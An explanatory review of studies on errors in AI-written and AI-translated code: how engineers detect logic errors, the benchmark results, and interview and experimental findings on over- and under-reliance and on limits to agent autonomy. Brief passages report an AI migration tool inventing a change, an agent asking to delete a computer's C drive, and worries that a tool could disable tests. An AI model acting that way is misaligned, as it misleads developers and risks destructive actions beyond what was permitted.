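# Relying on AI-written code that is sometimes wrong: how engineers find the errors and when such tools are still useful

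## What makes code right or wrong, and who checks it

Software engineers use AI language models to write new code from a description of what a program should do (*code generation*) and to rewrite a working program in another programming language (*code translation*). *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation* (Ibrahimzada, 2026) describes the goal of translation as a semantically equivalent program, meaning one that behaves the same as the original. The models sometimes make mistakes at both tasks, but code usually comes with something to check it against. Researchers have spent several years studying whether people manage to check it, what they miss, and when a tool that makes mistakes is still useful.

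Companies translate code because programs stay in use after their original languages fall out of favor. Many banks and insurers still run software in COBOL, a business language from around 1960 that few younger engineers know. Translating it by hand is slow. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere et al., 2020) cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent about $750 million and five years converting its platform from COBOL to Java.

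Engineering teams had routines for catching mistakes long before AI wrote code. A *unit test* is a small program that runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. To change a shared codebase, an engineer submits the proposed change as a *pull request*. In *code review*, someone else reads the change and accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections.

### Reported errors and silent ones

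Computers can detect some mistakes without a human reading the code. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that uses an undeclared variable or puts text where a number belongs, and it prints a message pointing to the line. Other code compiles but crashes with an error message when it runs, for instance when it tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, gathered 86,726 faulty programs from seven mostly older or smaller models. Of these programs, 52,669 would not compile and 34,057 failed while running. They left out programs that ran to the end and printed a wrong answer, because sorting those requires judging what the program was meant to do.

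Their omissions include the *logic error*, a fault in code that runs without reporting an error but gives a wrong result for some input. For example, suppose a Java function computes the average of two whole numbers as `(a + b) / 2`. Java drops the fraction when it divides integers, so the average of 3 and 4 comes out as 3. Python's single slash would give 3.5, so a translator uses Python's integer division and writes `(a + b) // 2`, which gives 3. Java rounds towards zero, while Python's `//` always rounds down, so the two lines look equivalent but give different results when the sum is negative and odd.

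| a | b | a + b | Java: (a + b) / 2 | Python: (a + b) // 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −4 | −2 | −6 | −3 | −3 |
| −4 | −3 | −7 | −3 | −4 |

The results differ only when the sum is both negative and odd, so every test with small positive numbers passes, however many there are. About a quarter of random pairs between −100 and 100 expose the fault, so a tester who draws ten such pairs still misses it about one time in eighteen (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

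Specialists also make this mistake. In their 2020 paper, Lachaux and colleagues present `(a + b) // 2` as a correct Python translation of a C++ function that returns `(a + b) / 2`, but C++, like Java, rounds integer division toward zero, while Python's `//` rounds down. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) lists the opposite mistake, using `int(x/y)` in a problem that called for rounding down, among typical bugs in model-written Python. For −3 divided by 2, `int(-3/2)` gives −1 and `-3//2` gives −2, and which one is correct depends on the problem.

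Languages differ in many such details. In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) give the examples of remainders, where `-7 % 2` is 1 in Python and −1 in Java, and rounding, where Python rounds 2.5 to 2 while C and Java typically round it to 3. Compiling the code does not reveal faults like these. *Kaizen* (2026) tested AI translations of scientific programs and found some that were almost entirely correct and others that compiled just as reliably but were never correct.

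### What the code is measured against

In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) describe code as having an "objective bar of quality", unlike AI-made music and art, whose quality depends on who is judging. But code is right or wrong only relative to a *reference*, meaning the original program, specification or set of expected results it is checked against.

For a translation, the reference is the original program. A translation *g* of a program *f* is correct if *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*, allowing for differences in how the two languages store the same value. A single counterexample, such as −4 versus −3 for the `//` version, is enough to show that a translation is wrong. Engineers can look for counterexamples by *differential testing*, which means running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

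A translated program can be correct where the original is wrong, which makes it an unfaithful translation. A standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps around to a negative number, so the Java function returns −147,483,648 when given 2,000,000,000 twice. The Python version returns the true average, 2,000,000,000, because Python's integers do not wrap. The program's owners should decide whether to keep the old bug, since they may know of other software that depends on it.

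New code has no original to compare it with, so engineers check it against a *specification*, a statement of what the code should do, and often a set of tests. Specifications leave things out. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which models fix real problems reported in open-source projects. One task in ten lacked information that a solver needed, such as an exact name or phrase the report didn't mention. Tests can also be wrong. Rabbi and colleagues inspected 150 code translations by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that had failed their tests. Some were correct and failed only because the test script omitted a compiler setting or allowed too little time. The researchers also found logic errors in the tests for four problems in one benchmark.

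Passing tests is weaker evidence that code is correct than it seems, because any practical set of tests covers only a sample of the possible inputs. The averaging function takes two Java integers, which makes 2 to the power 64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 580 years. How much the tests show depends on who chose the inputs and what they compared. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with `return 0`, so that it did nothing, and all the conditions that GPT-5.4 had written to test the function were still true. Weak tests have also distorted the scores people use to compare models. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues generated extra tests for SWE-bench in 2025 and found 345 AI-written fixes that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing.

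### How a translation model arrives at an answer

When a language model translates a program, it writes the new code in short pieces called tokens. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the source program and what it has written so far. The probability of a complete translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Greedy decoding, the simplest procedure, picks the most probable token at each step and produces one translation. Beam search keeps several partial translations at once and produces a list of candidates ranked by probability. Neither procedure runs the code, so a translation can be highly probable and still wrong.

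Some of the early research on how people handle flawed code translations used TransCoder, a system that Lachaux and colleagues built at Facebook in 2020. They trained it on public C++, Java and Python code, without matched pairs of programs, to fill in hidden tokens, restore functions they had scrambled, and translate functions into another language and back.

The researchers ran each of TransCoder's translations on ten random inputs and counted it as correct only if its output matched the reference function's on all ten. From Java to Python, TransCoder's first answer was correct for 35.0% of functions. Another 31.8% failed with an error while running, 17.7% ran out of time, and 15.6% returned a wrong output. When TransCoder generated 25 candidates per function, at least one was correct for 68.7% of functions.

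That higher figure assumes that someone has tests to pick out the correct candidate. TransCoder's own ranking was a poor substitute for tests. At least one of its ten candidates was correct for 64.4% of functions, but its top-ranked candidate was correct for only 49.0%. Both numbers also depend on what the test functions contained. *The test set for the TransCoder system* (2020) objected that the system's accuracy was unknown for programs with features missing from that set.

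### What current models get right, and what still goes wrong

AI models can now correctly translate most short, self-contained functions from one programming language to another. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven translators, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost general-purpose model. From Java to Python, the model scored 91.3% on a cleaned-up successor to TransCoder's test set and 99.6% on a second benchmark. On that second benchmark, it scored 99.3% from C++ to Python but 76.3% from Python to C++, probably because C++ requires the programmer to state the type of every value and Python does not, so the model has to infer the missing types.

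On whole classes, which are groups of functions that share data, the same model's score for translating from Java to Python fell to 30.9%. That does not mean two in three classes computed the wrong thing.

Fan and colleagues found that 53.3% of the failed classes they sampled across the methods they tested had a mismatched function signature, meaning that a function took or returned a different type from the one the tests expected, such as an array instead of a list. This is a real fault, but it tends to show up as soon as other code calls the function.

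Fan and colleagues manually sorted 570 failed translations of single functions. Of these, 49.4% had mismatched types or names, 18.3% broke the grammar of the language, 4.9% crashed, and 27.5% contained logic errors. In one logic error, the model had moved an assignment outside a loop, so the program compiled but gave wrong outputs. The sample mixes old and new translators, so the shares do not describe any current model. They also understate logic errors, because the researchers counted each failure only under its most severe fault and ranked logic errors as the least severe.

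Studies of newly written code have had similar results. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and found that researchers most often reported functional bugs, where code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. They also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found grammar mistakes easy to fix but had more trouble diagnosing misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (a negative odd sum is one example).

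AI *agents*, which are models that edit files and run commands by themselves over many steps, have quickly become able to complete longer coding tasks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Newer models handle much longer tasks.

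Results for whole programs have improved in the same way. Ibrahimzada reports that when GPT-4 translated two real projects, 8.1% of its translations passed the existing tests. A later system, in which separate agents analyse, plan, translate and check, passed 86.5% of tests across 118 projects. The first figure counts translations and the second counts tests, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain it. Results can improve further when more checking is built in. *ForTress* (2026) translated 1,015 of 1,021 Fortran routines into Python, and the output matched the original bit for bit on every test.

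*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on moving 20 open-source projects to a new language, framework, platform or build tool. It compared the results of 520 attempts with 130,118 outputs recorded from the original projects. The agent actually replaced the old technology in 340 attempts. Of those, 58% matched at least 99% of the recorded outputs and 26% matched all of them. Six other agents then had an hour each to look for differences between the originals and the 88 versions that had matched every output, and they found differences in 60.

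Some of the remaining faults are very small. In several agents' rebuilds of a web application, the home page ended up at `/` instead of the original `/#/`, which breaks people's bookmarks. A rewritten reader for YAML, a common format for settings files, treated a timestamp with a decimal comma as plain text. Hong and colleagues count a single mismatch as failure. That strict standard suits a library on which thousands of other programs depend, but it is harsher than many internal tools need. Their totals also combine cheap and expensive settings; the best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5, produced 5 flawless migrations out of 20. Still, an engineer who receives one of the near-perfect migrations faces the averaging problem on a larger scale, because the code is right on almost every input anyone would think to try.

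### Terms for relying on a tool that errs

Following earlier research, Weisz and colleagues define *trust* as how far a user is "confident in, and willing to act on the basis of," an AI system's output. By this definition, a user can trust a given tool too much or too little.

*Over-reliance* is accepting output that is wrong, as when an engineer merges the `//` translation because it looks right. *Under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right, as when an engineer rewrites a correct sorting function by hand because a model wrote it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount signs that it is wrong, as when a reviewer sees a test fail and assumes, without looking, that the test is out of date. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how often the tool is right. Given the scores above, a reviewer with calibrated trust might skim a short function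 translated into Python but read a whole class translated into C++ line by line.

To measure how well a checker finds errors, researchers need code whose faults they already know. They often use a *planted error*, a fault put into code on purpose to see who finds it. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong code that a checker flags as wrong, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct code that it flags as wrong. An *escaped error* is one that passes every check and gets accepted. How much harm it does depends on where the code runs.

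Suppose a reviewer reads 100 translations, 20 of them faulty, and flags 15 of the faulty ones and 8 of the good ones. The detection rate is 75%, the false alarm rate is 10%, and the reviewer misses five errors. A reviewer who flagged all 100 would have a perfect detection rate but wouldn't separate the faulty translations from the good ones, so a study has to report both rates. The same applies to automatic checks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) assembled 82,579 correct and incorrect fixes to evaluate tests written by AI agents, which must both reject the incorrect fixes and accept the correct ones.

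## Interviews on engineers' reactions to flawed translations

Weisz and colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether software engineers would use a code translator that they knew made mistakes. The researchers thought engineers might resist, because the tools they normally work with, such as compilers, very rarely introduce faults. For *Perfection Not Required?*, the team interviewed 11 IBM engineers who knew both Java and Python and whose work ranged from mainframes to healthcare software. None had come across an AI system that generated code before.

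In each one-hour interview, the engineer tried out a partly working prototype while thinking aloud. The left side of the screen showed a Java function that solved a programming puzzle, and the right side showed TransCoder's Python translation. Every engineer saw three versions of the prototype in the same order. The first showed only the translation. The second highlighted in red the tokens that TransCoder had given a low probability, and hovering over a token displayed its probability. The third added pop-up menus with alternative translations from the model's beam search for some of the highlighted passages. When an engineer picked an alternative, the prototype also made any matching changes further down in the code, such as renaming a variable.

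The interviewers told everyone that the translations came from an AI system and "may be imperfect." The Python code was valid but had two faults. TransCoder made a logic error in a loop, so the function returned wrong values. The researchers' own software caused the second fault by altering an error message while joining TransCoder's tokens back into ordinary code.

### Who noticed the errors

The paper identifies the engineers by number. P4, a software architect, noticed that the Python version's error message contained an extra space. P1, a research scientist, and P3, a senior engineer working on cloud software, both found the logic error by looking at the alternative translations. P1 was working out whether the code used the loop variable `i` as an index, saw that it did, and realized that the line `d[i] = i` was wrong and the alternative was right.

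Two in eleven should not be taken as a detection rate, because finding the errors was not part of the task, and an engineer who never mentioned the loop may have been busy talking about the interface. False alarms could not be measured either, since everyone saw the same faulty function and no one saw a correct translation.

The alternatives may not fully explain why P1 and P3 found the error. Both had already looked at the same function in two earlier versions, and the extra time could have helped. P1's remarks link the discovery to comparing the alternatives, but separating the two effects requires a comparison group. Later trials of highlights and alternatives included one.

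### Why the engineers wanted the tool anyway

Most of the engineers said even a flawed translation would be useful. Those who had modernized old software remembered the work as miserable. P4 called it "a rats' nest" of undocumented code and tests that nobody had run in years, and P9 maintained an application older than P9. P2 would rather correct small mistakes than retype everything. P6 would accept a head start "of any sort". P3 pointed out that a tool could save time even if it did only part of the job, and guessed that some people would be happy with one that was 10% effective while others would never be satisfied.

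The engineers' tolerance for errors also had limits. If a translation was "egregiously wrong", P6 would rather write the code himself. P0 worried that repeatedly stopping to fix something unrelated to the main problem would become annoying. P5 thought the tool would still be worth using if it made only small mistakes.

The mistakes the engineers called tolerable were mostly easy to deal with. P2's example was extra spaces, which take seconds to fix once someone sees them. A wrong loop might take no longer to fix, but someone has to find it first.

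The engineers would check translated code the same way they already checked each other's. P4 said that at least one other person reviewed every piece of code his team put into production, and he wanted the same level of trust in the translator. P0 tested any code he received, whoever had written it. In effect, they compared the translator to a colleague, who also makes mistakes, rather than to a compiler.

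This protection depends on how thorough the checks are. P2 said he would be happy if five or six test cases produced the same output as the original. Six random pairs of numbers would miss the rounding error in the earlier averaging function about 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.178). P4 wanted the tool to generate a large set of unit tests along with the translation, which would help if the tests covered cases like negative odd sums.

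### Checking the output without understanding the model

Most of the engineers interviewed said it was not important to understand how the AI had produced the translation. P7 didn't care, and P6 said he would be happy with magic. Weisz and colleagues concluded that engineers would accept the code because they had verified it, without first needing to understand the model. P9 made an exception for the architects in charge of a migration, saying they should know how the tool works because they are responsible for the project.

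The red highlights, which marked where the translator was unsure, confused many engineers. The interviewers hadn't told them that the translator was a neural network, and they assumed that it followed fixed rules. They couldn't see why such a program would be unsure about a comment, a bracket or the name of a function. P0 was baffled by a highlight on a line that he would have written "with 100% confidence".

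A correct token can have a low probability. Suppose there are two correct ways to write a loop, and the model gives the first token of one a probability of 0.5 and the first token of the other 0.45. Its confidence looks low whichever it picks, although both loops would work. An engineer who reads only the red passages would also miss any wrong token to which the model gave a high probability.

Six of the 11 engineers were skeptical of the highlights at first. The alternative translations helped, because the engineers could see that TransCoder had highlighted passages it could translate in more than one way. Several then thought of uses for the highlights. P10 imagined a checklist, and P5 thought they could show where to look in a large codebase.

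The engineers accepted not understanding the model, but they still needed to understand the code. P1, for example, had to follow what the loop did to spot the wrong line.

### Amazon's sessions with real migrations

The engineers had never used this kind of tool, so they were predicting how they would treat it. They and their interviewers all worked for IBM, and none of the engineers had to put the translated function into a product. The same research team later measured performance in a 2022 experiment.

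M, Omidvar-Tehrani and Anubhai (2024) studied a task closer to real work in *Evaluating Human-AI Partnership for LLM-based Code Migration*. They gave 11 Java developers whole open-source projects that an Amazon tool had upgraded from Java 8 to the newer Java 17. Each developer was randomly assigned a project that either compiled after the upgrade or didn't. The researchers warned the developers that the AI might have made mistakes, then gave them 20 to 40 minutes to review and debug the changes.

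Like the IBM engineers, these developers said they held the AI's code to the same standard as a teammate's. One expected it to work at the level of a junior developer. But they found reviewing the code frustrating. An upgrade like this involves choosing compatible versions of outside libraries, and developers who searched online for the right version found contradictory articles. Six of the 11 gave up on the review and started the upgrade from scratch. One of the six later decided that the AI's suggestion had been correct but incomplete, so starting over was a case of under-reliance.

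Another developer made the opposite mistake, trusting a change that the model had made up. They spent the whole session trying to debug the resulting errors and questioned the change only when the interviewer asked why they were so confident in it.

The paper pools the two groups, so it's unclear how many of the six who gave up had a project that failed to compile. The developers were also working on unfamiliar code, which probably made reviewing harder than on their own projects. Still, the sessions recorded what people did as well as what they said, and the same small group showed both over-reliance and under-reliance.

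Many of the developers wanted to see test results. By one participant's account, the tool changed the Java version, tried to compile the project, fixed two errors in turn, and reported the migration complete once the project compiled. The participant didn't mention the tool running any tests. Another developer said that for all they knew, the tool "could turn off all the tests". Another pointed out that code could compile and pass its tests but still bring in an insecure version of a library.

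### Decisions developers keep for themselves

By 2026, many developers were using agents. They have to decide whether to accept an agent's code and how much the agent may do without asking.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used a written survey with open-ended questions to ask Microsoft developers what they wanted AI to do over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers analyzed 1,535 answers from 448 people. Three language models sorted the answers by the highest level of AI autonomy each answer allowed, and two researchers checked a sample.

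| Highest level of autonomy accepted | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| AI does nothing, only makes suggestions, or produces work that a developer must approve | 74% |
| AI decides and acts, but a developer can veto it | 10% |
| AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement | 16% |

For coding, developers were typically willing to let AI produce the work as long as a developer approved it. For design and planning, they typically allowed only suggestions, and some wanted no AI at all in mentoring. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work. One explained that approving a code change "puts my name on it".

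Developers also had reasons other than fear of errors for limiting what AI does. The more they identified with a task, the less autonomy they would give AI. One wanted to keep writing code simply for enjoyment, an objection that a more accurate tool would not remove.

Developers accepted more AI autonomy in testing, security and code review than in writing code. Many saw AI as an extra safeguard in those tasks, and they usually still wanted the final say. But tests protect less against an AI's mistakes if an AI also writes the tests and nobody examines them.

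Other groups set similar limits on what to leave to AI. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion with 22 practitioners and academics in July 2026. The group broadly agreed that people should make decisions about a system's overall structure and remain accountable for them. For other decisions, scrutiny should depend on how uncertain the decision is and how hard it would be to reverse. One participant would accept a change without fully understanding it if the possible damage was limited. Another applied "the same level of distrust" to AI code as to human code, and used the same automatic checks for both. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), another survey of Microsoft developers, one respondent refused to let AI own critical decisions because they require accountability and long-term vision.

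These limits have held as agents have taken on more of the work. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared what four prominent early adopters wrote in 2025 with a 2026 survey of developers. Agents were much more involved by 2026, but people remained accountable. The comparison is loose because the four were unusually skilled engineers and the survey drew on a broader group.

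Engineers also want to limit what an agent may do on their computers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more comfortable letting an agent read files than giving it other kinds of access. 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data, 56.1% would never give it administrator rights, and 23.4% would never let it delete files. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's C drive.

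### How stated caution compares with practice

Developers also describe taking shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Others looked mainly at the agent's plan, skimmed its summary of the changes, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some deliberately checked less carefully, for instance when building a prototype that nobody would depend on.

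Checking was hardest when developers didn't know the code well. Several said they understood an agent's code less well than their own and had to review it again after every correction. One had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". A Java programmer new to Python could likewise think that `(a + b) // 2` looks right. These interviews predate the more reliable agents that arrived in late 2025, and the participants mostly delegated small tasks, so the interviews don't show how people review the much larger changes that agents make now.

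More recent studies have found similar gaps. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read each request called it exhausting.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. This matters because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reviews. Both habits are self-reported, so the survey doesn't measure how carefully developers read the code or how many errors they missed.

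## An experiment on translating with and without flawed AI drafts

In the 2021 interviews, most of the IBM engineers expected a flawed translation to help them. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) tested this expectation in *Better Together?* with 32 IBM employees who wrote software as part of their jobs. Each translated two programs from Java to Python, one from scratch and the other starting from drafts by TransCoder, the 2020 translation model.

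The programs were data structures that programmers often study but rarely write. A trie stores words letter by letter, so that "car" and "cart" share a path. A priority queue returns its most urgent item first. Each took fewer than 100 lines of Java. The trie also had two pairs of same-named methods (the named functions in a class), which made it harder to translate. Java allows methods to share a name if they take different inputs, but Python doesn't, so the engineers had to merge each pair or rename one of the two.

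The engineers had 30 minutes per program, and the researchers told them that this was too little time to finish. They could search the web and run their code. They knew that the Java original was correct and that the AI's translation might contain errors.

Half of the engineers received one draft and half received five. The researchers also varied the quality of the drafts, producing worse ones by making TransCoder choose less likely tokens instead of the most probable ones. They balanced the order of the tasks because people tend to do better on their second attempt, as these engineers did.

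### How the researchers counted errors

The researchers added unit tests to each of the 64 finished programs, then looked for the smallest set of changes that would make every test pass. Each change marked an error. They also counted missing documentation, since the task included translating the comments that describe each method. From these counts they computed two measures:

- *Error rate* = number of errors ÷ lines of code, leaving out blank lines and comments. It can exceed 1, because a single line can contain several errors.
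- *Share of correct methods* = methods that passed the unit tests without any changes ÷ all methods in the program. A method that the engineer never wrote counts as incorrect.

The two measures can rank drafts in opposite order. One of TransCoder's worse drafts of the trie had about 42 errors in 70 lines (an error rate of 0.60), but 7 of its 12 methods worked. One of the better drafts of the priority queue had about 9 errors in 57 lines (a rate of 0.16), but only 4 of its 9 methods worked. Each draft had five broken methods. In the trie, the errors were bunched together or did no harm, as when the model added a pointless line.

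### Better than working alone

| | Errors per line | Correct methods |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers working alone | 0.63 | 31.4% |
| Engineers working with drafts | 0.31 | 50.9% |
| TransCoder's drafts, unedited | 0.37 | 47.1% |

With drafts, the engineers' error rate was half as high and they got many more methods right. (The paper's text prints 34.1% for correct methods without AI, but 31.4% matches its table and the 62.1% increase it reports.)

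The averages for working without a draft leave out two engineers who gave up. One stopped after 17 minutes without having written a line of Python, and the other stopped after 13 minutes with five lines. Both knew less Python than they had thought. With a draft, both made good progress and ended up with fewer errors than the draft contained. One read the draft carefully, and the other began by writing tests. Counting their abandoned attempts would have made the drafts look even more helpful.

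The last row of the table makes the result less impressive. TransCoder's unedited drafts were better on average than what the engineers wrote alone, so submitting a draft unchanged would usually have beaten working without one. The 30-minute limit explains much of this difference. A draft already contains nearly every method, while someone starting from an empty file has to type them all. Given a full day, many of these engineers could presumably have finished a working translation by themselves.

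### Did the engineers improve on the drafts?

To find out what the engineers added, Weisz and colleagues compared each finished program with the drafts that its author had received. Seventeen of the 32 engineers had a lower error rate than their best draft, by 0.11 on average. Six fell within the range of their drafts. The other nine did worse than their worst draft, by an average of 0.04. (The paper's conclusion says that 59% improved on the drafts, but 17 of 32 is 53%.)

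Over the whole group, that is a net reduction of about 0.05 errors per line, or three errors in a typical-length draft. The share of correct methods did not improve. An engineer who fixes three of the four faults in a method lowers the error rate, but the method still fails its tests.

The engineers also did not make up for bad drafts. The worse drafts had 0.20 more errors per line than the better ones. After engineers had worked on them for half an hour, the programs based on the worse drafts still had 0.18 more errors per line.

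One person made the draft worse by deleting the documentation, which the instructions said to include. Many of the others who made their drafts worse never ran their code, though running it would have exposed many of the errors. This habit may be common among people who work with AI. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes a study of two JetBrains coding assistants in which people using AI ran their code less often per hour. The review lists this as a possible sign of over-trust.

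The researchers also checked whether the quality or number of drafts, the order of the tasks, the program, or experience with Python predicted who would improve on the drafts. Only recent use of Python did. The paper reports that engineers who had written Python in the past month were 15.3 times more likely to improve on the drafts than those who had last used it earlier in the year. That figure appears to be a ratio of odds, so the difference in probability is smaller than it sounds. If someone without recent practice had a 20% chance of improving on a draft (odds of 1 to 4), multiplying the odds by 15.3 would give a 79% chance, about four times as high. The study had only 32 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, it makes sense that people who know a language well are better at correcting code in it. But many companies would want a translator because their engineers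 don't know one of the two languages well.

### Fewer errors, but more faulty logic

The drafts also changed which kinds of errors ended up in the code. The paper gives each kind as a percentage of all errors, and the approximate counts below are based on those percentages.

| Kind of error | Example | Alone | With drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation error | a wrong assignment, condition or loop | 112 | 281 |
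| Language error | Java's `null` where Python needs `None` | 331 | 181 |
| Spurious code | a call to something that does not exist | 24 | 64 |
| Missing code | a method left empty | 96 | 17 |
| Missing documentation | a method without its description | 179 | 54 |
| Method that fails its tests | any of the methods counted as incorrect | 204 | 166 |
| Total | | 946 | 763 |

Translation errors rose from 11.8% to 36.8% of the total, and their number more than doubled. They are the table's closest match to logic errors, although a wrong array lookup can also crash the program. Language errors are usually easier to catch, because Python stops with an error message when it reaches `null` and won't start a program that wraps its methods in Java's curly brackets. The drafts spared the engineers many mistakes that Python would have reported, but left them with more of the kind that someone has to find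 without an error message.

One explanation is that the engineers left more code unwritten when they worked alone, and unwritten code can't contain translation errors. A missing method also counts as only one piece of missing code, while a badly translated method can contain half a dozen errors. This must account for some of the increase, but probably not all of it. The programs based on drafts would have had to be two and a half times as long as the others for both to have the same number of translation errors per line. Dividing the error totals by the average error rates suggests that they were only about 1.6 times as long.

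That estimate is rough, and the engineers working alone may have put off the hardest methods, where they would have made the most mistakes. But many of the faults were likely ones already in the drafts that the engineers missed. The 17 who improved on their drafts ended up with nearly the same mix of errors as the drafts had. They removed some errors of every kind and weren't especially good at finding faulty logic.

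The error rate fell by half largely because the programs were longer. Not counting failed methods, which the error rate doesn't include, the number of errors fell by only about a fifth, from 742 to 597. Having more of the program written is still a real benefit.

### From writing to reviewing

When they had drafts, the engineers spent much of their time reading and trying to work out why TransCoder had translated something a particular way. One described it as a "proofreading task". Another compared working alone to starting a new project, and working with the AI to "fixing legacy buggy code".

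Some engineers copied a whole draft and checked it line by line against the Java. Others built their program one method at a time, picking the best version from several drafts and testing as they went. A few hardly looked at the Java. One engineer reported consulting the AI's code much more than the original, which is risky because a reader who looks only at the draft can't tell where it differs from the original. One participant noticed that the model had changed `size - 1` to `size` in several places and thought that someone skimming the code could easily miss the change.

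The engineers found translating with AI drafts about as demanding as translating without them. On a standard workload questionnaire with scales from 1 to 20, they rated mental demand at 12.6 without AI and 12.2 with it. Effort and frustration were also slightly lower with AI, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When asked directly about the drafts, however, most engineers said the drafts had made the work easier and faster. Both tasks lasted 30 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the drafts would have saved time.

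The engineers also seem to have underestimated how many errors their drafts had. Eleven of the 32 said their drafts had few or no errors, but at least a third of the methods in every draft were broken. About 91% rated the quality as acceptable or better, which may be fair for a starting point but suggests that some had not seen what was wrong.

Having five drafts was harder than having one. Engineers with five rated their frustration at 9.1 out of 20 and their mental demand at 14.1, compared with 4.9 and 10.4 for those with one. Both groups got about the same share of methods right (51.6% with five drafts and 50.2% with one). Nine of the 16 engineers with five drafts said they had too many, while only three of the 16 with one wanted more.

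This matters when interpreting benchmark scores that count a success if any of 25 candidates is correct. Without tests, an engineer has to compare near-identical files to find the correct one. The layout may have made this harder, because the engineers had to switch between five separate files, while the 2021 prototype had shown alternatives inside a single translation, next to the passage in question.

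### Later experiments

Few researchers have run similar experiments on translation since. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, still relied on an experiment with TransCoder for its evidence on the quality of translations made with and without AI.

In a randomized study, *TransMap*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how long 24 computer science graduates took to find errors in programs that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, had translated from Python to JavaScript. Each program had one error, which either produced no error message or crashed the program somewhere other than the faulty line. Such errors are easy to make. For example, JavaScript's basic sort command treats numbers as text, so it puts 2, 11 and 5 in the order 11, 2, 5.

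Half of the graduates used an ordinary debugger. The other half also had a tool that ran both programs on the same input and reported the first line where their variables held different values.

| | Debugger only | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to find the error, under 20 lines | 452 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Median time to find the error, over 150 lines | 1,020 seconds | 286 seconds |
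| Unfinished tasks, out of 36 | 7 | 2 |

The times exclude unfinished tasks, so they make the group without the tool look faster than it was. Even so, that group typically needed 17 minutes to find one wrong line in a long program, with failing tests to guide them. The engineers at IBM had no such tests unless they wrote them, and they had only half an hour for everything, though some drafts contained dozens of errors.

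People can also check their work thoroughly and still miss many errors. In *Translating C To Rust*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied computer security students who had 20 days to translate a C program of 322 to 536 lines into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The students could use any tools, and 31 of the 33 tried language models. They also wrote their own tests, and most reported that their translations passed. The researchers then compared each translation with the original by *fuzzing*, or automatically generating large numbers of unusual inputs. None of the 31 finished translations behaved exactly like the C program, and on average they differed from it on 68% of the generated inputs.

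That percentage is a poor guide to everyday use, because fuzzing is designed to find odd inputs, and some of the differences were improvements, such as stopping safely where the C program might crash. But every translation had differences in its logic. Translations of the same program tended to fail on the same inputs, so comparing two students' versions would often have missed the problem. The study had no group working without AI, and the students were new to Rust, so it can't show how much the models contributed. Of the 31 students who tried the models, 20 called the generated code error-prone and hard to debug.

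Reading alone can also give false reassurance. In *Raw Pointer Rewriting with LLMs for Translating C to Safer Rust* (2025), ten volunteers with Rust experience each reviewed 20 changes that an AI-based tool had made to the way programs access memory. Each volunteer spent about 45 minutes and approved all 20. The researchers ran tests on 59 other changes and found that two were wrong. At that rate, a random set of 20 has about an even chance of containing no errors (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50), so the volunteers may have missed errors or there may have been none to find. Planting errors among the changes would have shown whether the volunteers could catch them.

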